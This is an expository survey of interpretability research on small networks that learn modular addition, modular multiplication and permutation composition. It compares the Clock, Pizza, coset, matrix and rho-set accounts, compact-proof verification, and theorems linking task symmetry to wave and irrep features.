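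To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned Pizza and those with mostly learned attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. Some networks may also run the Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

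This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form almost perfect circles. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers met that standard, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The standard was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves instead, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work. A network trained on an exactly symmetric task can therefore answer perfectly even though nobody has yet explained how it works, which counts against the idea that symmetry is enough for legibility.

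### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify it among the numbers from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. The numbers that share a remainder form an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and the answer is the only number in both sets.

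A wave can pick out a coset too. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, with the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, which is prime, it doesn't repeat exactly within the 67 numbers. But a step of 6 takes it through $66/67$ of a turn, so its values at 6 and 12 are very close to its value at 0. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked by such steps an approximate coset. In their account, a neuron fires when the answer lies in its approximate coset, and neurons with other frequencies narrow down the answer.

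They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose that a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, each adding a cosine of height 1 to the logits. The right answer then beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For addition modulo 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above 0.4, and for a modulus of a million, twelve give at least an even chance of a margin above 1.2. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $n$, and the number in the trained networks grew in the same way.

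The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, fixed and learned attention, and prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, the input to each neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Across a wide range of training settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in $a+b$. The exception to the logarithmic rule was an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used about $n/2$ frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

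Their template requires about $\log n$ frequencies and neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer. Both the Clock and Pizza algorithms fit it, but it predicts less than either. For example, it does not imply that a network restricted to one circle will fail on opposite numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks compute in the same way. They model the input to each neuron as

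$$\cos(w_ka+\phi)+\cos(w_kb+\phi').$$

If $\phi=\phi'$ in every neuron with frequency $k$, the inputs to those neurons depend on only two quantities, $\cos w_ka+\cos w_kb$ and $\sin w_ka+\sin w_kb$. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, and they fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the inputs depend on four quantities and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The circle of summed angles that the Clock requires cannot arise in the first layer from inputs of this form.

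Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59. With fixed or learned attention, most neurons responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close on the circle, as expected for a disc. The torus appeared in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side rather than added. They also examined a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. For the frequency they examined, two directions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice.

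Their measurements don't fully support this conclusion. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, networks with fixed and learned attention differed by only 0.03 in where their neurons responded most strongly, but by 0.78 in the similarity of the responses to $a$ and $b$, the test that Zhong and colleagues had used. Some neurons in the learned-attention networks also receive a wave in $a+b$, so attention must be doing part of the multiplication. This is consistent with the original network of Nanda and colleagues, whose attention heads formed products at only two of the five key frequencies. The two kinds of transformer may therefore differ mainly in how much of the multiplication happens before the MLP.

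### Matrices or cosets

Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that combine permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Permutations form a group in which the order in which they are combined can change the result. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that combines two permutations has 14,400 possible input pairs. The disputed networks are mostly MLPs with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for the first and second permutations.

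In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalised the Clock algorithm to any finite group. In their account, the embeddings store the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ that an irrep $\rho$ assigns to the two permutations, and the neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$. The output weights then compare this product with each candidate $c$ by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c=ab$, because $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$ is then the identity matrix. For the clock group, the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which gives the logits of the Clock algorithm.

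This predicts that the embeddings and output weights contain the matrix entries of a few irreps, the neurons contain $\rho(ab)$, and the logits are sums of traces. In the main network, trained on permutations of five objects, two irreps accounted for almost all the variation in the embeddings and 94 percent of the variation in the output weights. One is the four-dimensional standard irrep. The other has one dimension and records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The traces of these two irreps explained 85 percent of the variation in the logits. Deleting the standard irrep's $\rho(ab)$ component from the neurons raised the loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

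The evidence for the multiplication step was weaker. In the neurons that used the standard irrep, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11 percent of the variation, while terms in $\rho(a)$ or $\rho(b)$ alone accounted for 77 percent. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the product was present and that the network depended on it, but not how the ReLU neurons formed it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. Their account is easier to follow with an example of three cards in the order ABC. The cards can be shuffled in six ways, each named here by the order it produces: ABC (no change), ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA.

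The two shuffles that leave the first card in place, ABC and ACB, form a subgroup, which is a group inside a larger group. Following each of them with the same shuffle gives a coset. For example, swapping the first two places gives the coset BAC and CAB, which move the first card to the middle. The remaining coset is BCA and CBA, which move the first card to the end. Each coset therefore contains the shuffles that send the first card to a particular place.

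Putting the extra shuffle before the members of a subgroup, rather than after them, also gives cosets. If the subgroup is ABC and BAC, which leave the last card in place, these cosets group the shuffles by which card ends up last. BCA and CBA also form a coset in this grouping, since both put card A last.

Now suppose we shuffle the cards twice and want to know whether the first card ends up last. We only need to know where the first shuffle sends that card and where the second shuffle gets the card it puts last. The first card ends up last exactly when these two places are the same, so knowing one coset for each shuffle is enough.

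A neuron can make this comparison by adding two numbers. The first shuffle contributes −1, 0 or 1 if it sends the first card to the first, middle or last place. The second contributes 1, 0 or −1 if it moves the card in the first, middle or last place to the end. The sum is zero exactly when the places match. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so this neuron fires on only half of the mismatches, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires on the other half. When either neuron fires, the combined shuffle does not move the first card to the end, so the output weights can favour the shuffles that don't. With five objects there are 25 such questions, and the answers identify the permutation.

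Unlike the matrix account, this one predicts that a neuron's inputs are constant on cosets. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99 percent of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most of those gave nearly the same value to every permutation in a coset. Removing the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

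Stander and colleagues also tested how the contributions cancel. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$, as expected if a single neuron misses half the mismatches. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the one-dimensional irrep.

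Yet the two accounts make almost the same predictions about the logits. The trace of a permutation's matrix in the standard irrep is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. With three cards, the matrices are the symmetries of a triangle in the plane. Doing nothing leaves three cards in place and has trace 2, a swap leaves one and has trace 0, and moving every card leaves none and has trace −1. The trace for $abc^{-1}$ is therefore the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. The number of cosets that contain both $ab$ and $c$ is one more than this trace. Subtracting one from every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so the logits cannot show which method the network uses.

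### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that explains both sets of observations. They call it a $\rho$-set, a collection of vectors that an irrep permutes. For example, every symmetry of a triangle permutes the three arrows from its centre to its corners. Similarly, the standard irrep for five objects permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

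Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are the permutations to be combined and $z$ is a candidate answer. Each neuron uses two vectors from the $\rho$-set, $p$ and $q$, and a direction $u$ that it shares with the other neurons in its circuit. Up to scale, its weights are

$$p^\top\rho(x)u,\qquad -u^\top\rho(y)q,\qquad -p^\top\rho(z)q$$

for the first input, the second input and the output. The weight for $x$ is a sum of entries of the matrix $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also depends only on which vector the inverse of $x$ turns $p$ into. The permutations that turn $p$ into the same vector form a coset, so the weight is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

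A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every choice of $p$ and $q$. Adding up their contributions gives the logit

$$-\sum_{p,q}p^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})q\;\text{ReLU}\big(u^\top(p-q)\big).$$

If $z$ is the right answer, then $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the identity and the first factor is $p^\top q$. If the triangle's arrows have length 1, $p^\top q$ is 1 when $p$ and $q$ are the same and $-\tfrac12$ when they differ. The ReLU factor is zero when they are the same, so only the negative products remain, and the minus sign in front makes them raise the logit. For a wrong answer, the matrix turns some arrows into others. Some pairs with a nonzero ReLU factor then have a product of 1, which lowers the logit.

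The $\rho$-sets also help explain an earlier result. Permutations of five objects have two four-dimensional irreps, and Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard one far more often. Its smallest $\rho$-set has five vectors, while the other's has ten, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the other. The selection of irreps still varies with the random starting point, as the key frequencies do in modular addition, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers discover which irreps a network has selected only after training.

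### Compact proofs as a referee

Wu and colleagues compared their account with the earlier ones using compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues developed on networks that find the largest number in a list. The method turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only make the bound low or slow to compute. A good explanation should give a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation than trying every input.

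The program of Wu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

Suppose the right answer to an input scores 10 higher than any other in the idealised network. If the difference between the networks can reduce this margin by at most 7, the real network must also be right. If the difference could reduce the margin by 12, the input does not count towards the bound, even if the real network gets it right.

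The symmetry of the task reduces the computation needed for the second step. In the idealised network, the logit depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs and a single run is enough to find it. For a network with $m$ neurons and a group of $|G|$ elements, the computing time falls from order $m|G|^3$ to order $m|G|^2$.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100 percent. The $\rho$-set program took 0.75 seconds and proved a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4 percent. The bound was near 100 percent for roughly half of the networks (at least 95 percent for 45 of them) and zero for most of the others.

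The coset program proved no accuracy bound above zero for any network. The coset account requires the contributions to cancel when the places match, but many choices of numbers do this. The account allows some that also bring the sum close to zero for mismatches, which would make the network inaccurate. It also leaves the output weights largely unspecified, and the program must assume the worst about whatever the account leaves open. The matrix account doesn't explain the ReLU calculation, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either earlier account alone.

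The $\rho$-set program failed on some networks because $u$ varied from one pair of vectors to another, and on others because some pairs were missing. The networks with a varying $u$ had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7 percent. All 100 networks had neurons that used a single irrep and concentrated on cosets, so both earlier observations hold even in the networks that Wu and colleagues cannot fully explain.

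They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold. The results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have exposed some wrong explanations, but passing them was not strong evidence for the coset account.

A low bound, however, is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the bound also depends on how skilful the proof built from that explanation is. In the maximum-finding networks of Gross and colleagues, dropping one technique for bounding errors cut the guarantee from 70 to 35 percent, with the same explanation and about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also warn that worst-case errors can grow quickly through more components, even if the actual errors are small. This is a serious obstacle to using the method on large models.

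### How far symmetry settles the mechanism

Researchers used the symmetry of these tasks to decide where to look. The Clock and Pizza both use circles, and all three accounts of the permutation networks involve irreps. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved that, for any finite group, training makes each neuron settle on a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). They also prove that the neuron's weights take the form $p^\top\rho(x)u$, with one vector on each side of the matrix, the form Wu and colleagues found. The proof assumes that the neurons square their inputs and that the network is trained on the complete table. It does not establish that the vectors belong to a $\rho$-set.

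But researchers could not infer from the symmetry how the neurons combine these features. They could not infer it from the task's correct answers either, because each proposed algorithm produces them.

Part of the disagreement was about the level of description. The matrix multiplication account describes what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, while the coset account describes the inputs to individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset result as a refutation of the matrix account and conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, though their experiments cover only modular addition. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the matrix account is incomplete, and *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on that account.

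Other disagreements were about facts, such as whether attention multiplies the inputs or whether every pair of vectors in a $\rho$-set has a neuron. These facts affect how a network responds to an intervention, and they can differ between networks trained on the same task. Premise 1 of the symmetry argument therefore holds for some of these networks, but many others trained on equally symmetric tasks still lack a complete explanation.

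## Why a symmetric task produces simple features

The explained networks combine their features in different ways, but the features are always waves or come from the matrices of an irrep. According to premise 2 of the symmetry argument, this is because the tasks are exactly symmetric. Mathematical results support a connection, but every proof of it also assumes something about the network or its training.

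### Shifts and waves

Suppose that a matrix $M$ has one row and one column for each of the $n$ hours on a clock, and that moving all the rows and columns on by one hour leaves it unchanged. Each entry then depends only on the interval between its two hours, so $M_{g,h}=m_{g-h}$, where the subtraction is modulo $n$. Now multiply $M$ by a wave of frequency $k$, whose value at hour $h$ is $e^{2\pi i kh/n}$. Writing $d$ for the interval $g-h$, the result at hour $g$ is

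$$\sum_h m_{g-h}\,e^{2\pi i kh/n}=\sum_d m_d\,e^{2\pi i k(g-d)/n}=\Big(\sum_d m_d\,e^{-2\pi i kd/n}\Big)e^{2\pi i kg/n}.$$

The bracket is the same for every hour, so the matrix only rescales the wave. A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. If the entries for $d$ and $-d$ are equal, the eigenvalue is a real number, and the cosine and sine at frequency $k$ are both eigenvectors. Otherwise, the matrix can mix that cosine and sine, but the result contains no other frequency.

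On a four-hour clock, for example, let the entry be 2 for an hour with itself, 1 for neighbouring hours and 0 for opposite hours. The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the matrix doubles it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&1\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\-2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix turns (1, 0, 0, 0), a vector that picks out one hour, into (2, 1, 0, 1), which is not a multiple of the original. The same algebra applies to any table whose entries depend only on an interval. A table of how often two months occur together in text would qualify if the counts depended only on how far apart the months are. For a group in which the order of combining elements matters, the matrix has one block per irrep instead of one number per frequency.

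The complete table for modular addition has this kind of symmetry, so one might expect waves to come out of training automatically.

The eigenvectors don't have to be waves of a single frequency, because two frequencies can have the same eigenvalue, and any mixture of them is then also an eigenvector. The toy tasks usually present each number as an arbitrary symbol, equally different from all the others. The matrix of similarities between the symbols is then the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so a feature for a single number and a wave are both eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. Some other factor must therefore determine which features the network learns.

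### What invariance forces

One way to break it is to require that shifting the input does not change the output. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proved that under certain conditions this requirement forces the weights to be waves or, for a general group, irreps.

The argument is short for a single neuron with one weight $w_h$ per hour. Shifting the input one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If the shift doesn't change the output, the shifted and original weights compute the same function. The theorem assumes that two sets of weights of equal size compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a phase, a complex number $u$ of length 1. So $w_{h+1}=u\,w_h$ for every hour. Shifting by $n$ hours returns the original weights, so $u^n=1$. The only solutions are $u=e^{2\pi ik/n}$ for a whole number $k$, so the weights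 are a wave with a single frequency.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about phases. Marchetti and colleagues show that this assumption holds for several kinds of neuron and, with further conditions, for the first layer of a deep network. But their weights are complex numbers, which ordinary networks do not use, and they leave open whether attention satisfies the assumption. The theorem also covers only outputs that stay the same when the input is shifted, whereas the answer to an addition shifts with the input.

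### What a large margin rewards

Symmetry does not rule out messy solutions to addition. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point out that some networks add every pair correctly with weights that are not concentrated on any frequencies. They prove that these networks have smaller margins than networks made of single waves.

A network's margin here is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong logit, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. The margin matters because an earlier theorem showed that when training penalizes large weights, the best solution's margin approaches the largest possible value as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

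Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron with input weights $u_a$ and $v_b$ and output weights $w_c$ adds $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the logit for $c$. The square contains the product $2u_av_b$, and multiplying by $w_c$ makes it a product of three weights. Averaged over the whole table, the neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

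$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u_j\,\hat v_j\,\hat w_{-j},$$

where the hats denote Fourier coefficients and $j$ runs over the frequencies.

The size constraint limits the sum of the squares of these coefficients, while the margin depends on products of three coefficients. Suppose a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies. Each coefficient shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so each product shrinks by a factor of $2\sqrt2$, and the two products together come to only 71 percent of what a single frequency would give. A neuron therefore gets the largest margin from a limited amount of weight by using one frequency, which breaks the tie left by the matrix argument.

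The result for groups is similar. For permutations of up to five objects, every neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single irrep, and the network uses every irrep except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The theorem applies only if the network has enough neurons, which means at least 1,190 for five objects. For some other groups, the network may leave out more irreps, but each neuron still uses only one.

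The theorem explains single-frequency neurons better than it explains key frequencies. For addition modulo 113, it implies that the network uses all 56 frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on five. The theorem fits the one-hidden-layer MLPs without a learned embedding that McCracken and colleagues studied, which used about $n/2$ frequencies for addition modulo $n$. The choice of neuron also makes some difference. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with squaring neurons and a penalty based on the cube of each neuron's size, almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, the share at one frequency was typically about 90 percent.

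### How training selects an irrep

A theorem about the best solution does not show that training will find it. He et al., whose proof that each neuron settles on one irrep appeared in the discussion of permutations, analyzed training itself. They showed that each neuron's weights change to increase a quantity built from the same product of three Fourier coefficients, except that for a general group the coefficients are matrices.

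They then classified every point at which the climb could stop. Some can be reached only from starting weights that have zero probability. Others are unstable, and random starting weights almost surely lead away from them. The remaining points are the single-irrep neurons, whose coefficient matrices have rank one. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so for a four-dimensional irrep, two vectors of four numbers determine all 16 entries.

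The proof simplifies training. He and colleagues first train the directions of the weights while holding their scale fixed and small, so that the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. They replace the loss with an approximation that is accurate under these conditions. Strictly, the theorem applies only to this approximate loss, because it describes training as time goes to infinity and their bound on the error grows exponentially with time. They then freeze the directions and let the scale grow. Their proof that the trained network is always right covers only very wide networks and groups with an odd number of elements that can be combined in any order. For other groups, they rely on experiments.

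They also derive the logits for the groups covered by that proof. Apart from a constant, the logit is two units for the right answer $a+b$ and one unit each for $a+a$ and $b+b$. A network adding 5 and 4 modulo 113 would give 9 the highest score, with smaller peaks at 10 and 8. The smaller peaks arise because squaring $u_a+u_b$ produces $u_a^2$ and $u_b^2$ as well as the useful product $u_a u_b$.

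He et al. also prove how the random starting weights determine a neuron's frequency. If the phases are already aligned, the frequency with the largest initial amplitude comes to dominate, and its lead over the others grows exponentially.

The way that the data present the numbers can also decide the matter. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues represented each group element by a rearranged copy of one fixed list of numbers, $x$, instead of an arbitrary symbol. Their two-layer network combines $k$ elements in a row, and its starting weights are vanishingly small. They proved that it learns the irreps one at a time, with a sudden drop in the loss for each. The next irrep $\rho$ it learns is the one with the highest value of

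$$\frac{\|\hat x[\rho]\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where $\|\hat x[\rho]\|$ measures how much of the irrep the encoding $x$ contains, $n_\rho$ is the irrep's dimension, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for complex ones. When the task is to add two numbers on a clock, this amounts to learning the strongest frequencies in the encoding first. If $x$ contains twice as much of one frequency as of another, the score is eight times as high. The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, and that neurons which have begun to learn an irrep keep to it. Marchetti and colleagues observed the latter in experiments but did not prove it.

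The formula favours low-dimensional irreps. If the encoding contains equal amounts of a four-dimensional and a one-dimensional real irrep, the larger one scores half as much as the smaller when $k=2$ and $1/512$ as much when $k=10$. Yet He and colleagues observed the opposite for pairs of permutations of four objects, where neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps more often. Their explanation is that a larger irrep has more coefficients, so it starts with a larger share of the random weights, and training amplifies this lead. Marchetti and colleagues start with weights close to zero, which may account for the difference. In both analyses, the symmetry determines which irreps are available but not which ones the network will use.

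### How far the theorems reach

These theorems apply to networks much simpler than a transformer. None covers attention, and most require neurons that square their input or raise it to a higher power. Two-layer networks also become impractically large as the input gets longer. Marchetti and colleagues calculate that a two-layer network with the simplest version of these neurons needs at least $(k+1)2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ of them to add $k$ numbers modulo $n$ exactly, where the brackets mean rounding down. Modulo 113, that is 336 neurons for two numbers and 315,392 for ten. Marchetti and colleagues also design deeper networks that need far fewer neurons because the layers combine the numbers a pair at a time, but they do not prove that training would produce such networks.

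The proofs about addition and group composition also assume that the network trains on the complete table, and He and colleagues list training on part of it as an open problem. But Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30 percent of the pairs. Such a sample has no exact symmetry. If we add one to every $a$ in it, only about 30 percent of the resulting pairs will be in the original sample. The network still learned waves, even though its examples reflected the exact symmetry of the underlying rule only on average.

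Most importantly, the theorems show only that symmetry is enough to produce simple features when the other conditions hold. They don't cover what a network learns from a task without symmetry, so they can't support the strong form of premise 2, that legibility requires an exact symmetry.

A preference for large margins can apparently produce simple features from kinds of structure other than groups. Morwani and colleagues cite a proof by Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson about networks that learn logical formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", in which each variable appears once. In the networks with the largest margin, each neuron lines up with a clause, so one might detect "A and B". These features are at least as easy to read as a wave.

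### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

The theorems describe features in terms of the task's symmetry, so a researcher has to know the symmetry to recognise the features. This symmetry is easy to see in modular addition because the numbers keep their usual order when arranged around a circle. Multiplication modulo a prime is just as symmetric, but the symmetry is hard to see when the numbers are in their usual order.

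The powers of 3 modulo 7 take every value from 1 to 6 before repeating. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm.

| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number (power of 3, modulo 7) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cosine of frequency 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so multiplying numbers modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 6. For example, the logarithms of 5 and 4 are 5 and 4, which add to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which matches $5\times4=20$, or 6 modulo 7. Zero is excluded because no power of 3 equals zero modulo 7.

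The last row of the table shows a smooth wave around a clock with six hours. With the numbers back in their usual order, from 1 to 6, the same values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1, and the wave is hard to see.

A Fourier transform in the usual order does not help either. Let $\chi(a)$ be a wave of any nonzero frequency in the logarithm of $a$, modulo a prime $p$. Its coefficient at an ordinary frequency $j$, where $j$ is not zero, is

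$$\sum_a\chi(a)\,e^{-2\pi i ja/p}=\chi(j)^{-1}\sum_b\chi(b)\,e^{-2\pi i b/p}.$$

This follows from substituting $b=ja$ and using $\chi(ja)=\chi(j)\chi(a)$. The sum on the right doesn't involve $j$, and $\chi(j)$ has length 1, so the coefficient has the same size at every frequency. A single wave in the logarithm is therefore spread evenly over all the ordinary frequencies.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and applied the ordinary Fourier transform to the embeddings. The embeddings for addition and subtraction had a few strong frequencies, while those for multiplication used all frequencies about equally, with more weight on cosines than on sines. They concluded that multiplication relies on every frequency.

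Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues suggested the opposite. They froze the attention and MLP weights from a network that had learned addition and trained only a new embedding and unembedding on multiplication. This network learned multiplication, and frozen weights from multiplication also sped up the learning of addition. Transferring the embeddings instead made learning harder. We would expect these results if both networks add angles and differ only in which angle they assign to each number. But this evidence is weak on its own, because frozen weights from a network that had learned subtraction failed even when reused for subtraction.

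In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) wrote down exact weights for a two-layer network that multiplies modulo a prime. Each neuron's weights are waves in the discrete logarithm, and zero is treated separately. They then trained a network with 500 neurons on multiplication modulo 97. When they reordered its weights by logarithm, they found periodic neurons like those in their solution.

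Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, did the same for a transformer. (Nguyen groups Doshi and colleagues with those who found a dense spectrum, but Doshi and colleagues had already reordered the numbers.) The network had the same design and training settings as the one Nanda and colleagues trained on addition, but it learned to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. The powers of 3 modulo 113 also run through all of these numbers. Nguyen analysed the trained network twice, changing only the order of the numbers.

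| Measurement | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85 percent of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's strongest frequency | 5 percent | 93 percent |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency dominates. Nguyen counted a frequency as key if it was more than five times as strong as the median. The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Using a number other than 3 to generate the powers would relabel the frequencies but not change how many are key.

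Nguyen concludes that the network runs the Clock algorithm on logarithms. The reordered embedding and neurons support the claim about logarithms, but the evidence for the Clock is weaker, because Nguyen did not repeat the deletion tests of Nanda and colleagues and the Pizza algorithm would also use waves that depend on the sum of the logarithms.

If the proposed mechanism is right, deleting frequency 47 should leave the network unable to tell a product from its negative, and its accuracy should drop to about half. The logarithms of a number and its negative differ by 56, which is half a cycle, so any wave with an even frequency has the same value at both, and 47 is the only odd one among the four key frequencies. Even frequencies may also explain the excess of cosines that Furuta and colleagues found, since a function with the same value at $a$ and $-a$ contains no sines.

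The result held up in further training runs. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For the prime 113, about 80 percent of random starting points led to the same mechanism, with Gini coefficients from 0.45 to 0.61. Nguyen does not explain why the other 20 percent did not.

### Operations that hide an addition

Multiplication is one of many operations that become addition after relabelling. Another is $ab+a+b$, which equals $(a+1)(b+1)-1$. Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on this operation also used all the ordinary frequencies, as one would expect if the natural label for $a$ is the logarithm of $a+1$.

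Doshi and colleagues hypothesised that networks should generalise on any operation of the form $h(g_1(a)+g_2(b))$, which means relabelling each input, adding, and relabelling the result. Such an operation has an exact symmetry even if it is not a group operation. For instance, raising $a$ by one and lowering $b$ by one leaves $(a+b)^2$ unchanged. Experimental results fit this hypothesis fairly well. Furuta and colleagues found that transformers learned $(a+b)^2$ from 30 percent of the table but needed 80 percent to learn $a^2+ab+b^2$.

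In these tasks, symmetry affects both the form of the features and whether the network finds a general solution at all. This is some evidence for premise 2, but it concerns what training finds, not what simple mechanisms exist. Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand that computes any such polynomial, including those that networks fail to learn. It uses one multiplication circuit for each term and an addition circuit to combine the terms. A person can follow every step, even if the polynomial as a whole does not reduce to a single addition.

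### Reading a network whose symmetry is unknown

Before the reordering, the multiplication network's embedding looked like noise under the method that had worked well for addition. The noise came from the choice of basis, the set of patterns a researcher uses to describe the network's activity, and was not evidence that legibility is limited to addition. A failure to read part of a language model could also come from the choice of basis, so it doesn't show that the part contains nothing simple.

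The multiplication result also doesn't show that there is something simple to find in a language model. For multiplication, number theory supplied the right order in advance, and nobody has a comparable relabelling for the contents of a language model. Nguyen also trained a two-layer transformer to compute $a^b$ modulo 41. It gets every answer right, but its mechanism is still unknown. The reason could be that nobody has found the right basis, or that the mechanism is complicated.

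The 112 numbers in Nguyen's task have more than $10^{182}$ possible orders, so a researcher who searched for the basis by trying enough of them could probably find one that made an arbitrary set of weights look somewhat periodic. Sutter and colleagues identified a more severe form of this problem, in which a flexible enough map makes any network match any algorithm. Ordering the numbers by discrete logarithm avoids the problem because the task fixes that order before anyone looks at the weights, and the same order works for the embedding and nearly all the neurons.

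The embedding of Nguyen's network has an effective rank of about 10 out of a possible 112, whatever the order of its rows. A researcher who had never heard of discrete logarithms could therefore have seen that the embedding had some simple structure, but not what it was.

In special cases, the weights can reveal the symmetry. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on pairs made up of a signal and a transformed copy of it, without telling the networks which group the transformations came from. Training pushed each network to give both signals in a pair the same output. To combine two group elements, the researchers multiplied their weights unit by unit and looked for the element whose weights were closest to the product. This recovered the complete group table for addition modulo 6, the six symmetries of a triangle, and a third group with eight elements.

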